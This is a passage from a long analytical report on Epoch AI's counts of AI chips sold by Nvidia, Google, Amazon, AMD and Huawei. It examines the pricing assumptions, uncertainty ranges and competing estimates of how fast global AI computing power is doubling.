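Blackwell is a better test, and the model's count seems too low. Adding up the tops of the 90% intervals for every quarterly Blackwell estimate in the Epoch AI database gives 2.97 million chips, just under Huang's 3 million. The 90% interval for the total should be narrower than the sum of the quarterly intervals, because errors in different quarters partly cancel unless they share a cause.

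Epoch AI offers a few possible explanations:

- The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Removing the extra 0.3 million Hoppers would free about $9 billion, enough for about 0.22 million Blackwells, or roughly half the gap. Against this, Nvidia's executives were fairly specific about the split in 2025.
- Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions, such as the B100. That would raise the number of chips, but these versions are also slower, so the gap in H100e would shrink by less.
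- The Blackwell prices may simply be too high. To reach 3 million chips on price alone, they would have to fall by about 15%, to around $31,000 for a B200 and $36,000 for a B300. Both are below the bottom of the model's ranges.

Probably more than one of these is true. Nvidia also said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, which suggests that the model undercounts Blackwell. At that pace they would install about 930,000 chips in a quarter, while the model's estimate of Blackwell sales to all customers from May to July is about 660,000. The comparison is loose because some of the installed chips had been sold earlier.

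Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes checking the count without using prices, by comparing the parts that all the counted chips would need with estimates of what suppliers can make. Chips leave the factory before Nvidia records revenue for them, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this comparison allows for manufacturing delays and changes in Nvidia's inventory. The comparison could reveal an overcount if the chips needed more memory or packaging than the industry produced. An undercount is harder to detect because leftover parts could have gone into other companies' chips.

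### Revisions and disclosures in 2026

Besides the pricing bug, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its separate database of chip owners in April. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for that database, it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other," which inflated the total by about a million H100e, or 5%. The correction made the total match the sales figures, which were unaffected.

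US securities regulators are investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to November press reports summarized in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage, its focus is unclear, and it could end without charges. If it found that Nvidia had overstated compute revenue, the estimated number of chips would fall by the same percentage. If Nvidia had only recorded some sales too early, those chips would be counted in later quarters.

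Rubin's arrival will probably matter more. The model counts chips once Nvidia records revenue for them, and Nvidia had recorded none for Rubin by the end of July 2026. In its results for the following quarter, Nvidia said that Rubin racks had shipped, and secwatch.observer lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure among the recipients. From that quarter on, the model needs a price for Rubin and an estimate of its share of revenue.

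A rough calculation shows how much Rubin's share of sales matters. If 84% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue was compute, and 3% of that was software and cloud, customers spent about $88 billion on hardware. That would buy about 2 million B300s at $43,000 each, or 5.2 million H100e. If 10% of the money went to Rubins at $60,000 each instead (both figures are invented for illustration), the number of chips would fall slightly, but the computing power would rise 15% to 5.9 million H100e, because each Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s at 8 bits. At 16 bits, a Rubin counts as only 4.0 H100s, so the same change in sales would add less than 2%.

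## Counting the chips of Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Unlike Nvidia, the other large makers don't report their AI chip revenue every quarter, so Epoch AI uses a different method for each company, depending on what a supplier, an executive or an outside analyst has revealed.

### Google's TPUs

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU and pays Broadcom, a US chip designer, to turn it into a finished chip and order it from TSMC. Broadcom is a public company, so Google's spending on TPUs is buried somewhere in its reported revenue. Epoch AI extracts it in steps:

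TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom chips' share × Google's share ÷ average price

Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking products as well as the custom chips it makes for Google and others. Its executives have said custom chips make up 65–70% of the total. In fiscal 2024 the total was $12.2 billion, which gives $8–8.5 billion for custom chips. Besides Google, the only major customer for these chips was Meta, whose spending of about $987 million is public because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

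Broadcom's AI revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, including about $13 billion from custom chips. Epoch AI estimates Google's share in three ways. If Google's spending on TPUs grew by 75%, like its total capital spending, it reached $12–13 billion. If Google accounted for 90% of custom-chip revenue, as some estimates suggest, it spent about $12 billion. Other analysts' models give $11–13 billion.

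Price is harder, because Google and Broadcom don't publish it. Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make (silicon, memory, packaging and assembly) and then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers anything from 50% to 65% plausible. A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so the margin alone can change the count by more than 40%. The bank UBS estimated a margin of 55%, while Tan has firmly rejected a suggestion of 45–50%.

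| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 77 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 226 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 194 |

One semiconductor research firm's prices for the first three chips are within about 10% of these. The firm put the v7 at $8,000, which would mean 50% more v7s for the same money. But The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000.

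The mix of generations matters a lot because a dollar spent on the v6e bought three times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the v5e, as the last column of the table shows. There is little public evidence on when production moved from one to the other, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. The experts say TPU production lines switch quickly to the next chip, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. When Epoch AI adopted this view in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5% and its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%.

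### The jump in TPU shipments in 2026

Computing power also grew faster than the number of chips in actual shipments in 2026. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. The average TPU therefore became about 21% more powerful, going from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5.

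An average of 2.1 would fit a mix of about 80% v7s and 20% v6es. An average of 2.5 is above the v7's 2.33, so unless rounding explains the difference, some of the chips were newer than the v7. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the next TPU, the 8i, during its fiscal third quarter. Tan described the 8i as at least comparable to Nvidia's Rubin.

Broadcom's revenue is consistent with the estimate of 800,000 TPUs. Its AI chip revenue that quarter was $16.7 billion, more than triple that of a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If custom chips were still 65–70% of that, they brought in $10.9–11.7 billion. At the v7's price of $12,000, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, or 82–88% of the custom-chip revenue. HSBC had forecast a 78% share for Google in 2026. The estimate of 800,000 probably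 starts from the same revenue, so this isn't an independent check.

Google's share of Broadcom's AI chip revenue is also getting harder to estimate. Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists Meta's chips among those ramping up. If Epoch AI attributes too much of Broadcom's revenue to TPUs, it will overcount them. It could also undercount them. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes the v7 as a joint development with both Broadcom and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, and a count based on Broadcom's revenue would miss any TPUs that Google bought through MediaTek.

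Broadcom now delivers some TPUs for Anthropic, so TPU sales no longer equal Google's own purchases. This affects estimates of who owns the chips, but not the world total.

### Amazon's Trainium

Until February 2026, the best evidence on how many Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, were in use came from two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Epoch AI uses satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate how many chips are running there, which gives a minimum for the total.

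Estimating the total from this floor requires guessing how many chips are elsewhere. You et al. estimated that the sites held 1.3 million Trainium2s as of January 2026 and assumed that this was about half of the total, which gave an estimate of about 2.5 million. Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million, according to a note in its January 2026 database.

On February 5, Amazon told investors that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed," and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure dates from five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that these two issues create an error of perhaps 10%.

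Both inputs to the first estimate now look wrong. Epoch AI later put the two sites at about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, and that is 74% of Amazon's total rather than half. A revised model that uses a range for each share gives a median of 1.9 million chips and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is barely inside that interval.

The timing is still doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had 750,000 Trainium2s by the middle of 2025. Its delivery timeline has Amazon receiving the same total by then, with 300,000 in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025. That would leave no Trainium2s anywhere else, even though SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic was using a substantial number of Trainium chips before the two campuses opened. Either the chips arrived earlier than Epoch AI estimates, or the sites filled up later.

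Amazon's other chips matter less. Estimates of how many Trainium1 and Inferentia chips it deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, but each is worth only about a fifth of an H100. The difference between the low and high estimates is about 150,000 H100e, under 1% of the world total. As of February 2026, Epoch AI also left out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley had forecast production of about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025.

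Epoch AI ranks its Trainium estimate as its least certain. That ranking seems too pessimistic for Trainium2 through 2025, now that Amazon has given a number, but it still seems right for Trainium3 or for any single quarter.

### AMD's Instinct chips

AMD doesn't regularly report revenue from its Instinct AI chips separately from its other data-center revenue, but it has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from the MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates revenue for the other quarters, splits the revenue among chip models, and divides each model's share by its estimated price to get a chip count.

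In the third quarter of 2024, for instance, the model puts Instinct revenue at about $1.5 billion. The database lists these chips for the quarter:

| Chip | Number | Price | Revenue | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MI300X | 94,469 | $12,500 | $1.18 billion | 124,829 |
| MI300A | 43,514 | $6,700 | $0.29 billion | 43,119 |
| MI250X | 4,449 | $10,000 | $0.04 billion | 861 |

AMD designed the MI300A more for scientific computing than for AI, and most of those sold in 2024 went into a single supercomputer, El Capitan. About 25% of the H100e counted for AMD in that quarter therefore added little to the world's supply of AI computing power.

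AMD's figures for 2025 are less certain. US export controls stopped it from selling the MI308, a version for China, and demand for the new MI325X was weak. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct chips made up 25–40% of AMD's data-center revenue in the second quarter, or $0.8–1.3 billion, and that an MI325X cost $10,000–20,000. If all the Instinct revenue had come from the MI325X, AMD would have sold between 40,000 and 130,000 of them that quarter.

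The published ranges are narrower than this because the inputs rarely all take extreme values at once. Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. Epoch AI then reports the median result and a range that contains 90% of the results. The TPU estimates use the same method.

### Huawei and Cambricon

For Huawei, Epoch AI chooses among other people's estimates. They largely agree on 2024, when Huawei shipped 400,000–450,000 of its Ascend 910B, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. Estimates for 2025 differ much more:

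| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 555,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 393,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Bloomberg reported about 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The US Commerce Department put the total for all Ascend chips at 200,000, but it may have counted only those made entirely in China, and Huawei had also been using imported memory and processors made by TSMC.

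Epoch AI stays close to SemiAnalysis's estimates because they are the most detailed. Its 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, which excludes Bernstein's estimate. The interval therefore makes sense only if SemiAnalysis is roughly right, and a range that reflected the full uncertainty about Huawei would be much wider. The database lists exactly 100,000 910Bs and 12,500 910Cs for each of the first three quarters of 2024, so the quarterly figures are just the annual totals divided by four and are less informative than they look.

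Cambricon is much smaller, but its annual report allows a more careful count. The company sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Some were cheap "edge" chips for small devices, which Epoch AI removes as follows:

- From the growth rates in the report, Cambricon made 25,042 chips in 2024 and sold 38,943. Epoch AI takes the first figure as the number of Siyuan 590s, its main AI chip, because independent estimates are also 25,000–26,000. That leaves 13,901 edge chips.
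- Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each.
- Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
- Subtracting those from 117,436 leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

The first step is somewhat questionable because the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products, but this hardly matters. Even if every chip sold in 2025 had been a Siyuan 590, the count would be only 7% higher, and all the chips together equal about 29,000 H100e, less than 0.2% of the world total.

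### How much the ranges mean

Epoch AI's published ranges differ in width, but not always in line with the quality of the evidence:

| Estimate | Starting point | 90% range around the median |
|---|---|---:|
| Nvidia B300, summer 2025 | Company's AI revenue | −15% to +18% |
| Google TPU v6e, late 2024 | Supplier's revenue | −32% to +39% |
| AMD MI300X, summer 2024 | Partial revenue disclosures | −20% to +26% |
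| Huawei, all of 2025 (in H100e) | Analysts' estimates | −15% to +17% |
| Amazon Trainium2, total to 2025 | Executive's statement | about ±10% (informal) |
| Cambricon, 2025 | Annual report | none |

The uncertainty range for Huawei is as narrow as the one for Nvidia, even though Nvidia publishes its revenue and analysts' estimates for Huawei differ several-fold. Epoch AI calls its ranges for the number of Huawei chips "relatively unprincipled."

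The revisions of early 2026 are probably a better guide to the size of the errors. The estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36%, which added about 0.8 million H100e, and the estimated number of Trainium2s fell by 44%, which removed about 0.7 million. The world total therefore barely changed. Although this was partly luck, it does mean that the total is more reliable than the share of any smaller maker. The estimate for Nvidia affects the total most, because a 15% error in it is about 2 million H100e, more than Amazon or AMD had sold in total.

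### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI believes the makers it doesn't track supply less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this figure on fairly shallow research into each company, on estimates of how much memory and packaging the industry uses, and on the reasonable assumption that people would have heard of another maker as large as AMD. If the missing share were 10%, a count of 20 million H100e would imply a true stock of about 22 million.

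The known gaps suggest a smaller figure for 2025:

- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most are probably older versions, worth a small fraction of an H100 each.
- Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each worth about one H100. Even if it had, they would add just over 1% to the total, and it later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory.
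- Microsoft has deployed some of its own Maia chips but has released little information about them.
- Groq told investors to expect $500 million in revenue for 2025. Cerebras and SambaNova also sell AI chips, and there is little public information about how many.
- Gaming and workstation GPUs can run small AI models. Nvidia earns only about a tenth of its revenue outside data centers, and these chips are poorly suited to large-scale work.

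The database also omits older chips, because it starts in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia released the A100 in mid-2020 and was selling a little over 200,000 a quarter by mid-2022. If Nvidia had sold 200,000 in every quarter from the A100's release to the end of 2021, which is probably too many, the total would be 1.2 million chips, or about 380,000 H100e. This is less than 2% of the stock at the end of 2025, and some of those chips will have been retired.

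The gap could widen from 2026, as more companies order chips from Broadcom. In the revenue calculation above, $1.3–2.1 billion of custom-chip revenue in one quarter came from chips other than TPUs, for OpenAI, Meta and others. If those chips cost as much per H100e as the TPU v7, that money bought 250,000–400,000 H100e, more than AMD sold in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI may soon have to add OpenAI to its list of makers.

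### The world total

Epoch AI's first published total was more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that release to January 8. The chips' combined thermal design power was over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average electricity use.

The rows of the late January edition add up to about 18.1 million, or 17.4 million with the later correction to Trainium2. That edition's Nvidia figures stopped in late October 2025, and its Google figures were also incomplete. Adding about 2.1 million for Nvidia's sales in the rest of the year brings the total to 19.5 million, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of roughly 20 million for chips sold by the end of 2025. Fewer chips were running by then, because installation takes time.

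Epoch AI last updated the database on November 24, 2026, with Nvidia's sales through July, but its overview of AI chips from the same month still gives the count for late 2025. Sales growth provides a more recent estimate. Companies sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that pace, companies would have added 5.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.1 million in the second, bringing the stock to about 33 million H100e by the middle of the year. Another 9 million in the third quarter would bring it to 42 million.

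Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that refers to the stock, the roughly 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 would have grown to about 31 million by mid-2026, close to the estimate of 33 million. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so the agreement only shows that Epoch's figures are consistent.

### Shares by maker and by country

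The table gives each maker's share of the stock in the late-January edition, with Trainium2 corrected, and its share of the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly figures come from Voronoi's chart *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which also uses H100e.

| Maker | Stock, million H100e | Share | Sold in late 2025, million H100e | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 66% | 2.96 | 66% |
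| Google | 3.1 | 18% | 0.98 | 22% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 7% | 0.22 | 5% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% | 0.23 | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% | 0.13 | 3% |

Nvidia accounts for about half of physical chips, which is less than its share of computing power because its chips are more powerful than average. Its share of spending is larger than its share of computing power. A B300 costs about $17,000 per H100e, while Google pays Broadcom about $5,200 per H100e for a TPU v7 and a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $6,000 per H100e. Estimating computing power from spending alone would therefore badly undercount Google and Amazon.

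Google's share may have grown further in 2026. If total additions in the third quarter were between 7 and 9 million H100e, the 2 million H100e of TPUs shipped that quarter would be 22–29% of them. Including the Nvidia chips it buys, Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total and more than any other company.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It bases the estimate on customs records and data on domestic production.

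The estimates for each maker give a rough figure for China's share of the global stock. By the end of 2025, Huawei and Cambricon had sold about 0.75 million H100e, and Nvidia had legally sold about 0.35 million H100e of its weaker chips for the Chinese market. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 0.66 million for smuggled chips gives nearly 1.8 million, or 9% of the global 20 million. Without the smuggled chips, China's share would be between 5% and 6%, so including them raises the estimate by more than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves them out of its figure for China.

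## Three estimates of the doubling time: 10, 7 and 9 months

Between February 2025 and October 2026, Epoch AI published three estimates of how fast AI computing power is growing:

| Published | What is growing | Makers | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| February 2025 | Stock | Nvidia | 2019–2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| January 2026 | Quarterly additions | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 2022–2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
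| October 2026 | Quarterly additions | All tracked makers | 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

Most of the fall from 3.3 to 2.5 comes from starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2022. That part was already visible in the data Epoch AI had in January, so it doesn't reflect a slowdown during 2026.

### The stock of Nvidia chips since 2019

For the February 2025 estimate, Epoch AI added up the computing power of Nvidia's chips, generation by generation. These are the totals for the last quarter of each year, in quintillions (billions of billions) of operations per second:

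| Year | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 26 | |
| 2019 | 54 | 2.1 times |
| 2020 | 136 | 2.5 times |
| 2021 | 330 | 2.4 times |
| 2022 | 850 | 2.6 times |
| 2023 | 1,420 | 1.7 times |
| 2024 | 3,900 | 2.7 times |

The total grew about 150-fold in six years, and the sixth root of 150 is 2.3.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes the total as installed computing power and reports that it has more than doubled annually since 2020. The total did more than double per year on average, but it grew only 1.7-fold in 2023.

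The figure for 2023 is odd. In the older data, the stock grew by nearly the same amount in 2023 as in 2022. But Nvidia's compute revenue rose 3.4-fold that fiscal year, and in Epoch AI's newer sales data, Nvidia sold about four times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2022. Installation delays may explain part of the difference, or the older data may undercount H100s in 2023. Either way, the six-year average hardly changes, since it depends mostly on the first and last totals.

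### How log-linear regression works

For the January 2026 estimate, Epoch AI used log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the quarterly additions. If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the slope of the line gives the growth rate. In a fit to the raw numbers, the last few quarters would outweigh all the others because they are so much larger.

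Take an invented chipmaker that sells 1,000 chips in its first year and 8,000 in its second, and then doubles its sales every year. Logarithms to base 2 are convenient here because they count doublings:

| Year | Chips sold | Doublings since year 1 | Chips according to the fitted line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 3 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 4 | 12,100 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 5 | 32,000 |
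| 5 | 64,000 | 6 | 84,000 |

To find the slope, multiply each year's distance from the middle year by its number of doublings, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

slope = (−2×0 − 1×3 + 0×4 + 1×5 + 2×6) ÷ (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4 doublings a year

That is growth of 2^1.4, or 2.6 times a year, even though sales have only doubled each year since the first jump. A line through the last four years gives growth of exactly 2 times a year. The line through all five years also forecasts poorly. If sales double again, the company will sell 128,000 chips in year 6, but extending the line gives 223,000.

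The width of the 90% interval depends on how far the points lie from the line. In this example, the interval runs from growth of 1.8 times a year to 3.8 times a year. The calculation assumes that the underlying growth rate is constant and that one year's deviation from the line is unrelated to the next year's. Neither assumption is true of the invented chipmaker, and neither seems to be true of real AI chip sales.

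### One line through the surge of 2023

Adding up the rows of the January 2026 sales table gives these quarterly additions for all five makers, in thousands of H100e:

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | incomplete | 71 | 74 | 91 |
| 2023 | 117 | 245 | 394 | 534 |
| 2024 | 925 | 1,119 | 1,361 | 1,903 |
| 2025 | 2,718 | 3,047 | 3,892 | incomplete |

Additions rose 5.9-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023. Epoch AI links this surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the arrival of the H100.

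A line fitted to all 14 complete quarters gives growth of 3.9 times a year, while one fitted to only the seven quarters from the start of 2024 gives 2.7 times.

The longer line's errors also follow a pattern. Actual additions are 30% below the line in early 2023, 41% above it in early 2024 and 23% below it by the summer of 2025. A projection that extends the line would therefore start too high and grow too fast.

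Epoch AI's interval for its January estimate, 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, excludes the 2.5 it published in October. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the interval covers only uncertainty about the slope of a single line fitted to the whole period. It leaves out changes in the growth rate during that period and uncertainty in the chip counts.

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* avoids the problem by treating the surge separately. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. The remaining difference between 2.7 and 2.5 comes from newer quarters and revised data. For example, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by about 200,000 for 2024 and 900,000 for 2025, which lowers the growth rate a little.

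### Makers that enter the data in 2024

Another problem with the January estimate is that Epoch AI's sales data cover Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, even though these companies were already selling or using their own AI chips before then.

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, the recorded total rises from 117,000 to 925,000 H100e, or 7.9-fold. Without the three new entrants, it rises to 693,000, or 5.9-fold. As much as 29% of the apparent increase may come from the change in coverage.

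Epoch AI did not correct for this. It argued that the three makers accounted for less than 10% of chip production as of the first quarter of 2024, and probably less before that, so the effect on growth was likely minimal. But in its table they account for 232,000 of the 925,000 H100e added that quarter, or 25%. Amazon's early figures are speculative, but AMD and Huawei still account for about 13% of the total if Amazon is excluded.

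Epoch AI may have meant the cumulative total instead. By the end of that quarter, the database had recorded about 2.5 million H100e, and 232,000 is 9.3% of that. If it meant that total, the comparison is lopsided, because it sets one quarter of sales by Amazon, AMD and Huawei against more than two years of sales by Nvidia.

Repeating the regression with fewer makers gives a better idea of the effect:

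| Makers included | Growth per year, spring 2022 to summer 2025 | Growth per year, early 2024 to summer 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia only | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Nvidia and Google | 3.6 times | 2.9 times |
| All five | 3.9 times | 2.7 times |

The surge of 2023 explains why Nvidia's growth drops from 3.3 to 2.7. A change in coverage can't be the cause, because Nvidia is in the data from the beginning.

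In the longer period, adding the other four makers raises growth from 3.3x to 3.9x per year and shortens the doubling time from 6.9 months to 6.1. Most of this gap probably comes from the changes in coverage, because from 2024, when the data include all five makers, the five together grew no faster than Nvidia alone. The effect of those changes therefore seems moderate rather than minimal.

The most likely reason Epoch AI got 3.3 for all five makers, and not 3.9, is that it included the last quarter of 2025. The January table lists only about 1.5 million H100e for that quarter because Nvidia's figures stopped in October. Including that quarter and the incomplete first quarter of 2022 lowers the result to 3.4 and widens the interval to 2.9–4.0, close to what Epoch AI published. Revisions to the data during January could also have contributed.

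If Epoch AI did include the incomplete quarters, two errors partly canceled, because the new entrants raised the estimate while the missing Nvidia sales lowered it. The match with the 3.3 for Nvidia alone would then be more or less luck.

Starting in 2024 avoids both the change in coverage and the surge. Epoch AI also starts in 2024 in a separate analysis of how much computing power the largest cloud companies own, because it tracks Google's TPUs only from 2023 and a shorter history makes the totals unstable.

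### Growth of the stock and growth of additions

Even with perfect data, the stock and the additions would grow at the same rate only if growth had been steady for a long time. Suppose yearly additions have always grown by a factor of g, and call the latest year's additions A. The previous year's additions were A/g, those of the year before were A/g², and so on. Ignoring retired chips, the stock is the sum of all of these:

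stock = A × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = A × g/(g − 1)

If g is 2.5, the stock is always 1.67 times the latest year's additions, so the stock and the additions grow equally fast.

When growth speeds up or slows down, the multiple takes time to adjust. Call the factor by which the stock grew this year G. This year's additions then make up 1 − 1/G of the stock. If additions grow by a factor of g next year, the stock grows by:

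next year's growth of the stock = 1 + g × (1 − 1/G)

This equals G only when G = g, apart from the trivial case in which nobody adds any chips.

For example, suppose the stock and the additions have been growing sixfold a year, and growth in additions suddenly drops to 2.5-fold. The stock grows 3.1-fold in the first year after the drop, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third. The stock keeps growing faster than additions for years, although the difference soon becomes small.

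The next table shows the effect in real sales. It uses only Nvidia and Google, to keep coverage as constant as possible, and includes an allowance of 380,000 H100e for the chips Nvidia sold before 2022.

| Year | Growth in last-quarter additions | Growth of the stock |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 5.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 2024 | 2.9 times | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | 2.6 times | 3.0 times |

The growth rate of additions fell by more than half over these years, while the stock roughly tripled every year. Neither the surge in additions nor the slowdown was visible from the stock alone.

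The first row depends heavily on the allowance for older chips, and 380,000 is probably too high. Halving the allowance raises the stock's growth in 2023 to 3.7-fold. Removing it raises growth to 5.6-fold, because the count then starts from almost nothing in 2022. By 2025 the allowance makes almost no difference.

### Is growth still slowing?

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in additions has slowed further since the start of 2024, but it is not statistically significant. Constant growth with ordinary quarterly ups and downs could easily have produced the same pattern.

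The ups and downs are large because much of the growth comes from new generations of chips. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of chips Nvidia sold per quarter rose by only 50%, while its average chip became 2.8 times as powerful. The combined additions of Nvidia and Google grew by these amounts from one quarter to the next:

| Quarter | Growth over the previous quarter |
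|---|---:|
| Spring 2024 | 19% |
| Summer 2024 | 23% |
| Late 2024 | 50% |
| Early 2025 | 41% |
| Spring 2025 | 18% |
| Summer 2025 | 26% |
| Late 2025 | 24% |

The two quarters with growth far above the trend's 26% were when Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's TPU v6e first sold in large numbers. A trend measured from before such a jump to well after it tends to look as if it is flattening.

A simple test for slowing is to fit a curve instead of a straight line and compare its bend with the bend's standard error, the typical size of the error that noise would cause. For the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, again with only Nvidia and Google, growth slows on the best-fitting curve from 3.2 times a year to 2.5 times, which would be a considerable slowdown. But the bend is only 0.7 times its standard error, and with so few quarters it would have to be about 2.6 times to pass the usual 5% test.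 The data are compatible with a much sharper slowdown, or with faster growth. Epoch AI had about two more quarters of data in October, which helps only a little.

Spending data give a rough check on the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $51 billion on AI chips in the third quarter and $60 billion in the fourth. Multiplying the spending on each chip by its performance per dollar shows that they bought 21% more computing performance in the fourth quarter than in the third, slightly less than the 26% expected from the trend. But a single quarter could easily differ from the trend by that much, and these figures use total processing performance instead of H100e.

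Epoch AI suggests that the apparent slowing may be a lull between chip generations, since the October trend stops just before Nvidia's first Rubin revenue. This seems plausible, since growth also slowed in 2025 after Blackwell's first two large quarters, but it will be hard to confirm with H100e alone because Rubin's rating depends heavily on the number format used.

Google's growth in 2026 is evidence against a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter, which helped the overall trend. But this happened in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's figures at the time covered only the first month of that quarter. The doubling probably had little influence on the 2.5 figure, and will matter more once Epoch AI can include the full quarter.

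### Choosing a growth rate

The February 2025 rate of 2.3 times a year is useful for the long history of the stock of Nvidia computing power, since it covers several generations of chips and the years before ChatGPT. It is a poor guide to current sales because most of its period came before the surge and it leaves out Google, whose share of new computing power has been rising.

The January 2026 rate of 3.3 times a year describes how fast sales grew over the whole boom. Using it as a forecast assumes, in effect, that surges like the one in 2023 will keep happening. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published in May, used a similar rate for computing capacity, 3.4 times a year, to project the world's inference capacity from 2026 to 2032. Over six years, 3.4 times a year gives about a 1,500-fold increase, while 2.5 times a year gives about 240-fold. (Inference capacity can also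 grow at a different rate from peak operations, as Li found.)

That article compares supply with demand for tokens and estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year. Demand outgrows supply by a factor of 2.9 each year if supply grows 3.4 times a year, and by a factor of 4 if supply grows 2.5 times a year. At the slower rate, the shortage that Epoch AI warned about would arrive sooner if demand kept growing tenfold a year.

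Of the three estimates, 2.5-fold growth a year is the best starting point for projecting new chip sales from late 2026 onward. It uses the most recent data, covers the same makers throughout and includes no quarters from before 2024. It shouldn't be applied directly to the stock, which tripled in 2025. If additions to the stock keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the formula above gives stock growth of about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

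## From chips sold to chips running in data centers

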